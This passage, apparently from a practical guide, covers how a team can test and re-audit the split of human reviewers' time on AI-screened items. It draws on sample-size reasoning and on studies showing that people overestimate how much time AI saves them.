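The most direct way to test an uneven split of reviewers' time is to compare it with an even one. Software assigns a random 10% of items to the even split, and auditors check final answers from both groups without knowing which is which. In the 100-item example, the even split was 92.6% accurate and the uneven one 95.5%, so keeping 100 of every 1,000 items on the even split would produce about three extra wrong answers.

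However, to detect that 2.9-point difference reliably, the team would need to audit about 1,300 items per group, including the usual 25% allowance. At 100 even-split items per batch, that would take 13 batches and about 70 hours of auditing. If the difference is large, the team could detect it sooner.

If one split is faster but lets through more mistakes, the team can divide the minutes saved per item by the increase in the share of items with an uncaught mistake to get the minutes saved per extra mistake. A split that saves half a minute per item and lets through one more mistake per 100 items saves 50 minutes per extra mistake, so it is worthwhile only if fixing a mistake later takes less time than that.

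### Why estimates of time saved are unreliable

All of these comparisons need measured times, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants, using simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. One group predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When other people did the tasks, the average saving was 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance, and the easier tasks took 10 seconds longer with AI. Experience did not correct the mistake, as people first assigned to use AI were more likely to choose it again and to think it faster.

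In a companion study with 1,237 participants, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without help, but underestimated the time with AI by almost a minute. Using AI felt like less effort even though it took just as long overall, which may be why people expected it to be faster.

Participants in both studies had to write their own prompts, which took up much of the time. A reviewer whose assistant has already examined the item doesn't do this, so the error may be smaller. But *Counting the Bandages* cites a study by the research organisation METR in which professional software developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Software should therefore record the time from opening an item to submitting the answer, including the time spent reading the AI's output.

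### When to redo the split

A new AI model is the clearest reason to repeat the audits. The 299 clean audits tested the old model, and the new one may make different mistakes or state its confidence differently. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurements after any change of model, vendor or fine-tuning. Until the new audits are complete, the team can return the fast-tracked items to review.

A change in the items can be harder to notice, since the software and the reviewers stay the same. The team should track the share of items in each class and each confidence band, and audit any new class separately. A small continuing audit of fast-tracked items also helps. If their error rate rises to 5%, auditing 20 a week gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake within three weeks. One mistake is weak evidence that the error rate has risen, but it is a good reason to run a larger audit.

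Reviewers also improve with practice, as the raters in the Google DeepMind study did. By the accuracy formula, a reviewer whose evidence becomes 20% clearer needs only 69% as much time to reach the same accuracy. A team can repeat a small part of its timing trial after the first few weeks, and again whenever many new reviewers join.
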